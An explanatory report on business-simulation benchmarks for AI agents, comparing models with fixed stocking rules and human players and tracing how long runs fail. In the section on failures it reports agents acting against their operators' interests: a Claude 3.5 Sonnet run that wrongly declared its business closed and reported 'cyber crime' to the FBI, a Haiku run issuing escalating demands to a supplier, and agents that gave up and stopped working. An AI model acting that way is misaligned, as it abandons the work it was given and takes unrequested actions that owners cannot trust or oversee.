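Rankings only show how models compare with one another. For an outside standard, Andon gives one person's result on the original test and a calculation of what a good strategy could earn on version 2.

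The person played for five hours through a chat interface, with the same tools and instructions as the models and no prior knowledge of the task. They finished with a net worth of $844 and sold 344 items. Sonnet's average net worth was more than two and a half times as high, but its worst run ended far below the person's single run. Backlund and Petersson expect that people's results would vary much less than models' results. That is plausible, since a person is unlikely to forget for weeks that the machine is empty, but one run by one person isn't enough to show it.

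The human's game also lasted only 67 simulated days, and the machine was still selling at the end, whereas every model's sales had on average stopped before its run ended. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 102 days. More time might have helped the human, who was still learning the business, although Sonnet also sold about three times as many items per day. Backlund and Petersson describe the human and Sonnet as roughly equal on cash alone, which is what version 2 counts. The claim that models had overtaken people in early 2025 therefore depends on counting unsold stock as wealth.

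Andon later dated the first model to beat the human baseline to May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, according to technews (2026), *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of a post by the company. But Sonnet and o3-mini had already beaten the baseline on average net worth in the February paper. Andon may have applied a stricter standard by then, such as beating the human in every run, but the summary doesn't mention one. The comparison is with one beginner on a test that Andon has since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would compare with an experienced shop manager.

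Version 2 has the $63,000 estimate instead. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is 26 per cent of that estimate, and Astra's is 25 per cent. Carbon made about $44 a day over the year, whereas Andon thinks a good strategy could make $206 a day once it is running.

The estimate assumes a half-price discount, which seems optimistic but has some support. Andon found that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, so the simulated suppliers will lower their prices substantially for a buyer who persists. But if the realistic maximum were half the estimate, the best model would already have reached just over half of that maximum.

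If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would reach $63,000 in the summer of 2031, but the rise may not be steady. A model that worked out how to buy at half price might reach $63,000 in one jump, and if the true maximum is lower, scores will level off before reaching that figure.

Andon Labs designed the test, ran the models, recruited the human player and calculated the ceiling, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run businesses. By August 2025 it had seven AI-managed vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). In September 2026 it opened a research preview of Pion, which *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes as its platform for autonomous companies. Pion gives an agent email, a phone, a bank account and a web browser so that it can run a customer's business. Steadily rising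 scores make that product look more attractive. Andon has also run a vending machine in the offices of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models it ranks.

Andon publishes results that weaken this case. It reported the poor scores of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 within days of their release, and the website that links to Pion also hosts Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which shows real agent-run businesses losing money. Andon says it began the vending test to check for dangerous capabilities, and it warns that many unsupervised AI businesses could cause accidents. None of this suggests that Andon adjusts its scores. But Epoch AI copies its figures from Andon's leaderboard, so Epoch's page is not an independent check, and an owner with a large budget at stake would do well to repeat the test with their own harness.

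## Comparing models with a simple stocking rule in larger business simulations

Andon's $63,000 estimate of what a good strategy could earn is only a calculation. For several larger business simulations, however, the designers wrote a set of fixed rules, ran it in the same simulated market as the models and recorded what it earned. An owner could run such rules on an ordinary computer for almost nothing, so a model that earns less than the rules would be a poor choice for the job, even if it earned more than every other model.

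In AutoVend (October 2026), Shi and colleagues ran five models and one stocking rule in the same network of 20 vending machines. The rule made more money than four of the five models.

### Twenty machines and one warehouse

The agent starts with ¥40,000, an empty warehouse and 20 empty machines that each hold up to 200 units. Six machines are at worksites, six at commercial sites such as hotels and sports venues, four in residential buildings, two on campuses and two in offices. The agent chooses what to sell from a catalogue of 1,372 products and can set a different price on each machine.

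Moving stock from the warehouse to a machine requires a staff visit, which costs ¥35 per machine per day however much the staff do there. Restocking the whole network costs ¥700, so an agent that does this once a week spends ¥100 a day on average, and one that does it every working day spends about ¥500. Rent on the machines adds ¥80 a day, and storing each unit in the warehouse costs ¥0.03 a day. If a customer buys an expired product, the agent pays a ¥1,000 fine.

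The score is net assets, defined as cash plus all unexpired stock at cost. AutoVend has no suppliers to bargain with and no customers demanding refunds, so it tests a narrower set of skills than Vending-Bench 2. The agent mainly has to choose good products, price them sensibly and decide when a visit is worth the ¥35 it costs.

### How AutoVend calculates sales

The simulation first gives each product in a machine a score for how strongly it attracts customers that day. A popular product starts with a high score, especially at a site where people like that type of product. The score falls if the price is above the product's reference price, if fewer than five units are on display or if the machine is partly empty. When a machine is half empty, the score of every product in it falls by 29 per cent. Weather and holidays also affect the score.

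The software then adds up the scores on each machine and calculates how many purchases to expect:

expected purchases per day = *U* × *W* / (*U* + *W*)

*W* is the total attraction of the products in the machine. *U* is a fixed number for each machine that represents the option of buying nothing and sets an upper limit on daily purchases. If *U* is 40 and *W* is 80, expected purchases are about 27 a day. If the agent adds enough products to double *W* to 160, expected purchases rise only to 32, because many of the customers who buy the added products would otherwise have bought something else from the same machine.

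The simulation then divides the purchases among the products in proportion to their scores. Random noise, which partly carries over from one day to the next, makes a few good or bad days hard to interpret. When a product runs out, the simulation discards the remaining demand.

To fit this model, Shi and colleagues used six months of sales records from 99 real machines, covering 220,128 units. They estimated each product's popularity from its sales, adjusting for how long it was on display and how busy the machine was. They also estimated which types of product sell best at each type of site. They then scaled each simulated machine so that typical stock would produce the recorded sales. They estimated that a full machine stocked with the most attractive products would have about 16 times the attraction of a typical real machine but only 1.42 times the sales.

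As a check, they refitted the model without the last eight weeks of data and used it to predict sales in those weeks for 67 machines. The predicted total was within 0.7 per cent of actual sales. Predictions for one machine in one week were much less accurate, with errors that added up to 47 per cent of sales, compared with 56 per cent when each machine's average from the previous four weeks was used as the prediction.

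Shi and colleagues chose the price elasticities, weather effects and profit margins themselves rather than taking them from the sales records, and they did not check the price and weather responses against real data. AutoVend is therefore better evidence of how well a model stocks machines than of how well it prices products.

### The stocking rule

The rule builds on a standard result in inventory theory, the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Too few papers mean lost sales, and too many mean unsold papers. The best quantity depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes:

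critical ratio = cost of a lost sale / (cost of a lost sale + cost of an unsold unit)

The ratio is how often the stock should be enough to meet all demand. If a lost sale costs ¥2.00 in profit and an unsold unit costs ¥0.50, the ratio is 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.8, so the stock should be enough 80 per cent of the time. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, the seller should stock 0.84 standard deviations more than the average, or about 117 units.

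At a stock of 117 units, one more unit has a 20 per cent chance of selling and an 80 per cent chance of being left over. The expected gain from adding it (0.2 × ¥2.00 = ¥0.40) equals the expected loss (0.8 × ¥0.50 = ¥0.40). Adding stock therefore raises expected profit up to 117 units and lowers it beyond that.

The best quantity depends on how much an unsold unit costs the seller. If the unit will soon expire and the seller loses ¥2.00 on it, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the seller should stock only 100. If the unit can stay in the warehouse for ¥0.10, the ratio rises to 0.95 and the best quantity is about 133.

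Shi and colleagues' rule estimates average demand and its variability from the previous 30 days of sales. It sets a stock target using the newsvendor ratio and restocks the sites weekly. When ordering from the supplier, it allows for delivery time and subtracts stock on hand and on order. With a target of 117 units, 40 in stock and 30 on the way, it would order 47. The rule also chooses products by past sales and tests small price changes to see which increase gross profit.

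The stocking rule uses only information that is also available to the models. Unlike a model, it makes the same calculation on day 170 as on day 10 and needs no notes to keep track of an order in transit.

### Four of five models earned less than the rule

Each model ran AutoVend three times. The table shows average net assets after 180 days. Because every run starts with ¥40,000, the table also compares each model's gain with the stocking rule's gain of about ¥171,000.

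| Model or rule | Net assets (¥) | Standard deviation (¥) | Gain as a share of the rule's | Gain per dollar of model fees (¥) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 34,000 | 158% | 1,117 |
| Stocking rule | 211,000 | 2,000 | 100% | no fees |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 17,000 | 63% | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 27,000 | 55% | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 11,000 | 37% | 3,235 |
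| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 42,000 | 30% | 1,920 |

The rule's standard deviation comes from running it with three different sets of random numbers, whereas all the models' runs used the same set. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the rule, and none of the other 12 runs did. GPT's lead is about five standard errors, narrowly above the 4.3 that the usual test requires with only three runs. The result also covers only five models, three of which are their makers' lighter models. A stronger model from Anthropic or DeepSeek might have beaten the rule.

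GPT seems to have won by keeping its machines full of good products. Its shelves were 89 per cent full on average, compared with 65 per cent for the rule, and its choice of products was almost as good as the rule's. DeepSeek's shelves were nearly as full as GPT's, but it chose much weaker products. Claude's machines were empty on a quarter of machine-days, even though the warehouse held products it could have put in them.

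The rule may have kept too little stock because the newsvendor calculation treats demand as fixed, whereas in AutoVend a fuller machine attracts more customers. The models' instructions mention this effect. Shi and colleagues estimate that GPT could still have earned about ¥30 more per machine per day with better prices, or ¥109,000 over the run if it had captured the full gain. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on the untested price responses.

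For a business of this size, a model's performance matters far more than its fees. The figures in the table imply that a run cost about $3 with DeepSeek and $240 with GPT, a difference of about ¥1,700 at roughly seven yuan to the dollar. GPT finished with ¥175,000 more than DeepSeek. DeepSeek earned the most per dollar of fees, but an owner who chose it for that reason would have ended up with less money.

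The models did not clearly improve with experience. Shi and colleagues compared daily growth in net assets on days 16 to 45 with growth on days 136 to 165, and growth was lower in the later period in 13 of the 15 runs. DeepSeek earned more gross profit in the later period but spent most of the increase on storage and visits. The simulated year starts on 1 January, so the first period is in midwinter and the second in late spring, and the season may explain some of the decline. The result is still disappointing, since an agent with months of sales data should know much more about its customers than one with two weeks.

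### Seven other simulated businesses

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated supermarket for 180 days. The store sells 96 products drawn from real grocery records, each with five possible suppliers. The models start with 30,000 in simulated money and pay 600 a day in rent.

Several simulations involve online shops, including E-Commerce Bench, the year-long simulation with fraudulent suppliers. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as AutoVend, gives the agent a shop to run for a year without holding any stock. When a customer orders something, the shop buys it from a supplier, who ships it. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop that sells to businesses in several countries, so the agent also has to deal with tariffs and permits. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang,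 2026) puts the agent in charge of an established clothing store for 30 to 45 days, often just before something goes wrong, such as the failure of its biggest supplier.

Two simulations are closer to the work of a chief executive. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has the agent run a startup for a year, choosing contracts and assigning eight employees to them. About a third of the clients are dishonest and greatly increase the work after the agent accepts a contract. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has the agent run a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent decides on prices, advertising, research and deals with large customers.

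The table lists the four simulations that report a numerical result for a rule or a designed strategy.

| Simulation | Starting money | Best model | Rule or designed strategy | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailBench | 30,000 | 24,351 | 131,510 | not tested |
| MerchantBench | ¥3,000 | ¥59,460 | ¥24,480 | ¥217,610 |
| Business Arena | $80,000 | $188,488 | $436,195 | not tested |
| StoreBench, short tasks | a working store | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

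StoreBench scores run from 0 to 1. Profit accounts for 70 per cent of the score, prompt deliveries and refunds for 20 per cent, and attendance for 10 per cent. The RetailBench figure comes from the best model's best run, and the other model figures are averages.

### When models beat rules and when they lose

Most models lost to carefully designed rules. In Business Arena, the best of 15 models gained about 30 per cent as much as the strongest strategy that Pan and colleagues wrote. That strategy estimates demand for each product and country, updates the estimates as sales come in and uses them to set prices, advertising and orders. In CEO-Bench, no model matched the rule-based result, and only three finished above $1 million even in their best runs. On StoreBench's short tasks, all seven models scored below a scripted policy called smart-triage.

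MerchantBench is an apparent exception, but its rule is much simpler. Ten of its 16 combinations of model and harness beat that rule, though several did so by very little. Once a day, the rule removes products that have stopped selling or have supplier problems and replaces them with products from a market report. It doesn't estimate demand, and its products were about as popular as the average item in the catalogue, so beating it shows only that a model can do better than routine product replacement.

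YC-Bench uses an even cruder rule, which always accepts the contract with the highest reward and assigns every employee to it, without checking the client's history. The simulation's main trap is that dishonest clients offer attractive rewards, and the rule does nothing to avoid them. He and colleagues point out that a model should be able to beat the rule by avoiding bad clients and choosing the right staff. Beating it is therefore weak evidence of skill, though doing worse would be a serious failure.

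The RetailBench strategy, by contrast, uses data that the simulation hides from the models, such as the quality of each supplier, so a model could manage the shop very well and still earn far less. Its result of 131,510 is a useful estimate of how much money can be made in the market, but it isn't a fair standard for judging the models.

Even a fair rule can have a built-in advantage. Pan and colleagues wrote several strategies and compare the models with the best one, whose score is partly luck. But some of the other strategies also beat most of the models, so the result doesn't depend on that one strategy. In StoreBench, smart-triage passes 97 per cent of the tasks and the best model passes 49 per cent. But Raghuvanshi and colleagues set each pass mark midway between the scores of the two best honest scripts, so the best script passes almost by definition. The average scores, 0.764 for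 smart-triage and 0.700 for the model, are a better measure of how far behind the model was.

### Staying in business

All 15 AutoVend runs made a profit, even though they lost to the stocking rule. In Business Arena, however, 51 per cent of runs ended with less than the initial $80,000, and only four of the 15 models avoided a loss in all ten of their runs. In YC-Bench, seven of the 12 models finished below their starting capital on average.

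RetailBench produced the worst results. Its initial budget would cover 50 days of rent with no sales. Zhang and colleagues report only each model's best run, which ended after 58 to 73 days for four of the seven models. Two models reached day 180, but both finished with much less than the 30,000 they started with.

One reason for the difference is how quickly fixed costs use up the starting money. In AutoVend, the starting money would cover 500 days of machine rent, ten times as long as in RetailBench, so an agent has time to recover from a bad first order. An owner trying a model in a real business could give it similar leeway by choosing a business with low fixed costs.

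A model with high average profits can also have a serious risk of failure. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol turned ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,000 on average, and none of its five runs went bankrupt. GPT-5.5 came third with an average of ¥702,000, but two of its five runs went bankrupt, both on day 17. Fan and colleagues recorded ten bankruptcies in 90 runs, across four models. An owner choosing by average profit alone would have ranked GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.8, which averaged ¥498,000 and never went bankrupt.

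### Why fixed rules do so well

Running a shop requires many small decisions, and a program can make all of them every day. The designed strategy in RetailBench checked or changed 38 products a day. The models dealt with fewer than eight, although some of their shops sold more than 30 different products a day. The models also tended to choose suppliers by price, picking the cheapest of the five 56 per cent of the time. They picked the one with the best quality 21.5 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. The cheapest supplier can cost a shop more in the end, because low quality leads to returns and bad reviews.

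Models also failed to make full use of what they had learned. In E-Commerce Bench, an honest supplier has a fixed minimum price for each product, so a price it has accepted once remains possible later. A program could store the lowest price so far and aim for it in every new negotiation. Fan and colleagues found that, across 8,647 repeat orders, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing prices down over the year. The best learner, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, negotiated lower prices over repeated orders.

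A model can avoid some of this by writing its own rules. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program that calculated the full cost of delivering each product to each country and undercut competitors only when the margin would still be at least 15 per cent. Gemini finished first. In MerchantBench, GPT-5.6 Sol used a short formula to price 50 products at once. The formula took the higher of 1.7 times the purchase cost and the purchase cost plus ¥6, then rounded up to a price ending in 0.9.

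A model that writes a program may still choose the wrong rule for it. In one Business Arena run, MiniMax M2.5 also used a pricing program, but the program charged the same price in every country and sold 98 of 142 orders for less than they cost to deliver. The strongest agents in CEO-Bench wrote code to forecast cancellations and future cash but still earned less than the simple rule they were compared with.

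### People, longer runs and changing rankings

The studies differ on how models compare with people. In MerchantBench, three people with no experience of running an online shop averaged 3.7 times as much as the best model. In StoreBench, 11 people with such experience scored about the same as the best model and lower than smart-triage. The human score in StoreBench may be slightly inflated, because Raghuvanshi and colleagues allowed people one retry and counted one selected result per task, but averaged three attempts for each model.

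The scoring probably explains part of the disagreement. StoreBench gives no extra credit for earning more than the best script, and its tasks last only 30 to 45 days. In MerchantBench, a shop can reinvest its profits for a year, and the score has no upper limit. People in MerchantBench handled 9,442 orders on average, compared with 1,929 for the best model, and won through volume despite a lower profit margin than the model's. They also stayed active all year, while many models gradually did less.

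StoreBench also has a year-long task, on which the models did far better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.976, up from 0.700 on the short tasks, and three other models scored above 0.96. Raghuvanshi and colleagues compare these scores with smart-triage's 0.764, but that is the script's average on the short tasks. The scoring formula allows a fairer comparison, with the best script on the same task. DeepSeek earned at least 97 per cent as much as that script, counting only earnings above what an owner who never acted would have made. So the best models roughly matched the best script on the long task, but because scores are capped, we can't tell from them whether any model beat it.

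This result doesn't show that models are better at long jobs than short ones. The long task had no planned crises, and the models had more time to think and a different harness, Claude Code. The harness alone can make a large difference. In MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues ran every model with both a minimal harness and Hermes, a harness that adds planning, memory and the ability to run code. Average net assets were 53 per cent higher with Hermes, and Qwen3.7-Max's result nearly tripled.

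The ranking of models also changes from one business to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena but fourteenth of 18 in E-Commerce Bench, where two of its five runs went bankrupt. It also went bankrupt in two of three YC-Bench runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led the short tasks in StoreBench but came last in MerchantBench under both harnesses.

Many of these tests come from companies with an interest in the result. Staff at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, worked on MerchantBench, Business Arena and E-Commerce Bench. A Qwen model had the highest average in MerchantBench, although its three runs varied widely. Models from other companies came first in the other two.

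### What a rule adds to a model's score

Without a simple rule for comparison, a large profit is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money by 14 in E-Commerce Bench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro multiplied its by only 2.4 in Business Arena. GPT may have traded more skilfully, or its market may have been easier to profit in. Fan and colleagues' leaderboard compares models only with one another and with the starting money, so it can't show which explanation is right. In Business Arena, the designed strategy multiplied its money by 5.5, so Gemini missed most of the available profit.

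The rule benefits somewhat from its writers' knowledge of the simulation. Shi and colleagues knew that AutoVend's products have fairly steady underlying demand, which suits a newsvendor calculation. A real shop owner would have to discover this. But the models received similar help, because their instructions explain that daily sales vary randomly around an underlying rate and that a longer period gives a better estimate of it.

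A stronger objection is that rules can handle only what their designers expected. AutoVend's rule cannot answer an angry customer or notice that a supplier is lying, and AutoVend never requires it to. A model's main advantage over a program is that it can read an unfamiliar message and respond sensibly, so a test without such messages favours the rule. Results from AutoVend therefore apply best to routine stocking. In StoreBench, the smart-triage script beat every model on average across tasks that included supplier failures and sudden falls in demand. This is some evidence that scripts can also cope with trouble, although the same people designed the script and the crises together.

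An owner could use both, with a program calculating the orders and a model dealing with suppliers, changing the product range and overriding the program when something unusual happens. AutoVend would be a good place to test this, by giving each model the stocking rule as a tool. If Kimi K3 then earned ¥211,000 or more, its earlier shortfall would have come from the routine calculations. If it still earned less, it would be overriding good orders with worse ones, and the owner would do better to leave ordering to the program.

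## Finding where long runs go wrong

Two agents can end the year with the same $400 for different reasons. One may have stopped restocking in April after misreading an email, while the other traded every day but overpaid for its goods. An owner has to read the transcript to find out what happened, since it records what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what those tools returned.

### Reading backwards from the failure

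The strangest message in a failed run usually comes long after the mistake that caused it. The mistake is easier to find by starting with daily sales, cash and tool calls, locating the last day the business worked normally, and reading forward from there. The run goes wrong at the first action that relies on something untrue or ignores something the agent has already seen. Identifying that action requires comparing what the agent wrote with what the simulation recorded at that moment.

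He et al. describe long-term coherence as four successive steps, which help classify failures. An agent must perceive a fact, record it, retrieve it later and act on it. Suppose a client in YC-Bench, their startup simulation, keeps cheating the agent. The agent may never notice the pattern, or may notice it but write nothing down. It may also write a warning but not look at it later, or read the warning and accept the client's next contract anyway. YC-Bench shows the model the agent's notes on every turn, so an agent that breaks its own written rule there has failed at the last step.

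Published transcripts tend to be the most dramatic ones, so they show how a failure unfolds but not how common it is. To count failures, Fan and colleagues wrote a detection rule for each of ten failure patterns and applied the rules to all 90 runs of E-Commerce Bench. Every model triggered at least five rules, and Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered all ten, but the models that triggered fewer didn't end up with more money. A mistake in a transcript may therefore have had little effect on how much money the model made.

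### A false belief about a delivery

The best-known failure appears in the original Vending-Bench paper (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025), which includes excerpts from the shortest of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs. That run lasted about 18 simulated days.

The agent ordered stock, and the supplier's confirmation gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent told its sub-agent to fill the machine. Deliveries could arrive later in the day, and the storage room was still empty, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent could have fixed this by waiting for the arrival email or checking the storage room again the next day.

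It concluded instead that the system had failed. It also misremembered the rules, believing that the business would fail after ten days without a sale. A run actually ended early only if the agent couldn't pay the $2 daily fee for ten days in a row, and it had enough money for months of fees. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts, and at message 193 it wrote to an "Executive Team" about an imminent collapse. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business.

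The simulation had no way to close a business, so the fee continued. The agent had declared the business closed and treated each charge as theft. At message 311 it complained to "All Departments" about unauthorised fees, and at message 359 it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The emails were simulated and never reached the FBI.

Whenever a model stopped using its tools, the harness sent a standard reminder to continue the mission. In the first such exchange that Backlund and Petersson print, the agent replied that the business was dead and its assets now belonged to the FBI. It then wrote an imitation of a federal crime database, which listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still under attack. Later it declared the business "metaphysically impossible" under the laws of physics. At message 471 it announced its own silence, and its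 last message, number 1,076, was empty.

By the agent's own figures, it had lost only twelve daily fees and still had 95 per cent of its money. The run went wrong at the failed restock, well before the agent emailed the FBI. The agent could have used each later piece of evidence to correct its error, but it reinterpreted the evidence to fit. For example, the continuing fee showed that the business was still open, but the agent took it as proof of a crime.

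Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences, which the software couldn't execute, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages.

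One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after declaring its business a failure at message 245 and spending hundreds of messages on complaints and stories about itself. At message 1,081 it noticed that an email about its order was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It then had the machine filled and made some sales. The information it needed had been in its inbox, which suggests that an automatic stock check after a failed restock might have prevented some of these collapses.

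### Whether memory explains the collapse

These agents could see only their latest 30,000 tokens, so a full memory was an obvious possible cause of their failures. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's memory filled with the average day it stopped selling.

| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
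| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two dates is 0.167, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns don't seem to come from memory limits.

That figure is low because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Across the other eight, the correlation is 0.81. This doesn't prove that full memory caused the collapses either, because under the 2,000-message limit, an agent that did more each day both filled its memory sooner and had fewer days in which to sell. Nine averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

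Memory can also fail in two ways. A model may handle a long text badly, and *The Horizon Gap* notes that models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near either end. Or the model may lose a fact because the harness has deleted it. The 2025 comparison is mainly evidence against the first explanation, because Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after the memory was full and the text had stopped growing. The second explanation remains possible, because the harness began deleting old messages at that point and seven of the nine models stopped selling afterward.

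But a second test suggests that deleted facts weren't the main problem. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. YC-Bench later tested newer models, keeping only the latest 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns of a run. Three of the four models earned the most with 30 turns, and one of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, earned more than twice as much as it did with 20. The fourth, GPT-5.4, did best with 20. All four did worse with more turns than their best setting.

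Andon Labs later hypothesized that frequent compaction made Claude Opus 4.8 forgetful at maximum reasoning effort, which is compatible with the 2025 findings. Backlund and Petersson asked whether agents collapse when their memory fills, while Andon's hypothesis concerns how often agents lose detail once it has filled.

Frequent compaction is a plausible reason for Opus 4.8's lower scores at maximum effort, but the amount of deleted text can't fully explain poor trading. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each lost roughly four context windows' worth of history over the year, yet Opus 4.7 was the best negotiator of the 18 models and Kimi K2.6 was the worst. Memory loss is also unlikely to have caused the FBI run, because the agent went wrong within days, when the delivery email was probably still in its context.

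### Poor commercial judgement

Some of Opus 4.8's failures do look like forgetting. Andon Labs reports that the model rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capital letters, such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". An agent that remembered its first plan would have had little reason to start the second. Its machine may also have been mostly empty because it lost track of what it had in storage.

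Opus 4.8's pricing in Vending-Bench Arena is harder to blame on memory, because the agent had the evidence it needed and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Customers there almost always choose the cheapest option, but Opus 4.8 priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices. It refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, and justified this as "premium positioning".

Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", which is more than many models earn in a year of the simulation. Better memory might have stopped repeated payments to the same fraudster, but an agent doesn't need to remember earlier events to be suspicious of a snack wholesaler that charges thousands of dollars for membership. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was less robust to manipulation, which may have contributed.

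In E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues found that agents fell for membership scams only three times in 90 runs. Most losses came after an agent had signed a deal, when the supplier sent defective goods or too few of them. Agents often went back to the same suppliers. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent had dealt with at least twice. Agents aren't told which supplier sent a bad batch, so they have to work it out from their own records.

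Models contacted fraudulent suppliers at similar rates, but Claude Opus 4.7 placed an order after 4 per cent of these contacts and GPT-5.6 Sol after 32 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol still earned the most of any model, because most fraudulent suppliers in this simulation overcharge or deliver less than was ordered rather than taking everything. Ordering from fraudulent suppliers this often would be far more dangerous in a business where one fraudulent payment could use up the whole budget.

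### Lessons that don't last

AutoVend's agents had a notebook that survived compaction but still repeated mistakes. Shi and colleagues traced four cases in their network of 20 vending machines, but caution that the cases don't show how common each mistake is.

In the first, on day 170, Kimi K3 checked the warehouse's total stock of 4,701 units but not the stock of each product, and planned 49 transfers to machines at seven sites. The simulation rejected all 49 because the warehouse didn't have enough of the products requested.

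Another Kimi K3 run placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of the products had no sales then. The warehouse already held 2,158 units of one of them when the agent ordered 80 more. The agent never changed the order to reflect what it had learned about demand.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wasted money on visits to machines. On day 126 it paid ¥35 to visit a campus machine and added four units. The machine had earned ¥5.14 in gross profit since a visit the day before.

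The last case is the clearest example of an agent correcting an error and then repeating it. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. After the simulation rejected the transfers, the agent sent the three units to one machine. On day 168, it requested the same four transfers and made the same correction. It fixed the error after each rejection but didn't change the plan that had caused it.

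An agent may not follow a rule even after writing it down. In a YC-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on turn 7 that it should work on one task at a time, along with a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline. On turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting them. The instructions may have contributed, since they told agents to "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". But they don't explain why Grok 4.20 noted that it was nearly out of money and then took a contract from a client whose jobs had always failed.

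Notes can also preserve a mistake. In Shi and colleagues' MerchantBench, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. This was false, because each product in the simulation has its own demand. The belief stayed in the agent's memory, and its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. An owner reviewing an agent's notes should therefore check that they are true as well as that the agent keeps them.

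### What has faded and what persists

The long, bizarre meltdowns of early 2025 seem rarer now. All 15 AutoVend runs in October 2026 made a profit, and the four traced failures are ordinary operating mistakes. When the simulation rejected its 49 transfers, Kimi K3 ended the day and waited for a delivery, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have done in the FBI run.

False beliefs also persist in less obvious forms. On day 282 of a MerchantBench run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly recalled that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in its shop with 83 days left, and corrected itself only after day 285 had passed. In E-Commerce Bench, agents began 177 days with an overdrawn bank account. On 66 of those days, they could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money already in their shop's online wallet.

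Some agents also still give up. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 of a MerchantBench run that its shop couldn't recover, and did nothing in 355 of the 523 remaining periods in which it could have acted. More often, agents gradually became less active. Even with the better of two harnesses, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 62 per cent of the periods available to it in the first quarter of the year and 37 per cent in the last. An owner is likely to notice this kind of decline later than an email to the FBI, and may take months to do so.

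These MerchantBench runs used models from mid-2026, which their makers have since replaced. But poor buying continued at least until November, when Claude Fable 5.2 was overpaying for its stock.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Researchers have tested several remedies, but few of the tests isolate one change in a business simulation. Zhang and colleagues made the clearest attempt in the first version of RetailBench, in March 2026, by adding a separate planner. In each simulated day, the agent could first study its results and revise a written strategy, but couldn't buy or reprice anything. It could then act on the strategy but not change it. This was meant to stop the agent from changing course after every small setback.

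With three models in the easiest setting, shops using this planner lasted 62.6 days on average. They lasted 59.1 days when the agent reviewed its work once a day, 53.1 when it did so after every action, and 53.7 with Plan-and-Act, an earlier planning method. The gain over the daily review came entirely from GPT-5.2, whose shop lasted 81 days instead of 64, while GLM-4.6's and Kimi K2's shops closed slightly sooner with the planner. A hand-written policy with access to hidden information kept its shop open for all 180 days. So a planner may help some models, but their shops still closed far earlier than the policy's.

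A richer harness, Hermes, had a larger effect in MerchantBench, raising average net assets by 53 per cent. Seven of the eight models did between 11.5 and 188 per cent better with it, while Kimi K2.6 did 4 per cent worse. Because Hermes adds memory, planning, code execution and reusable skills together, the test can't show which of them helped. The shrinking shop, the wrong end date and the early surrender all happened under Hermes, so its memory and planning tools didn't prevent those failures.

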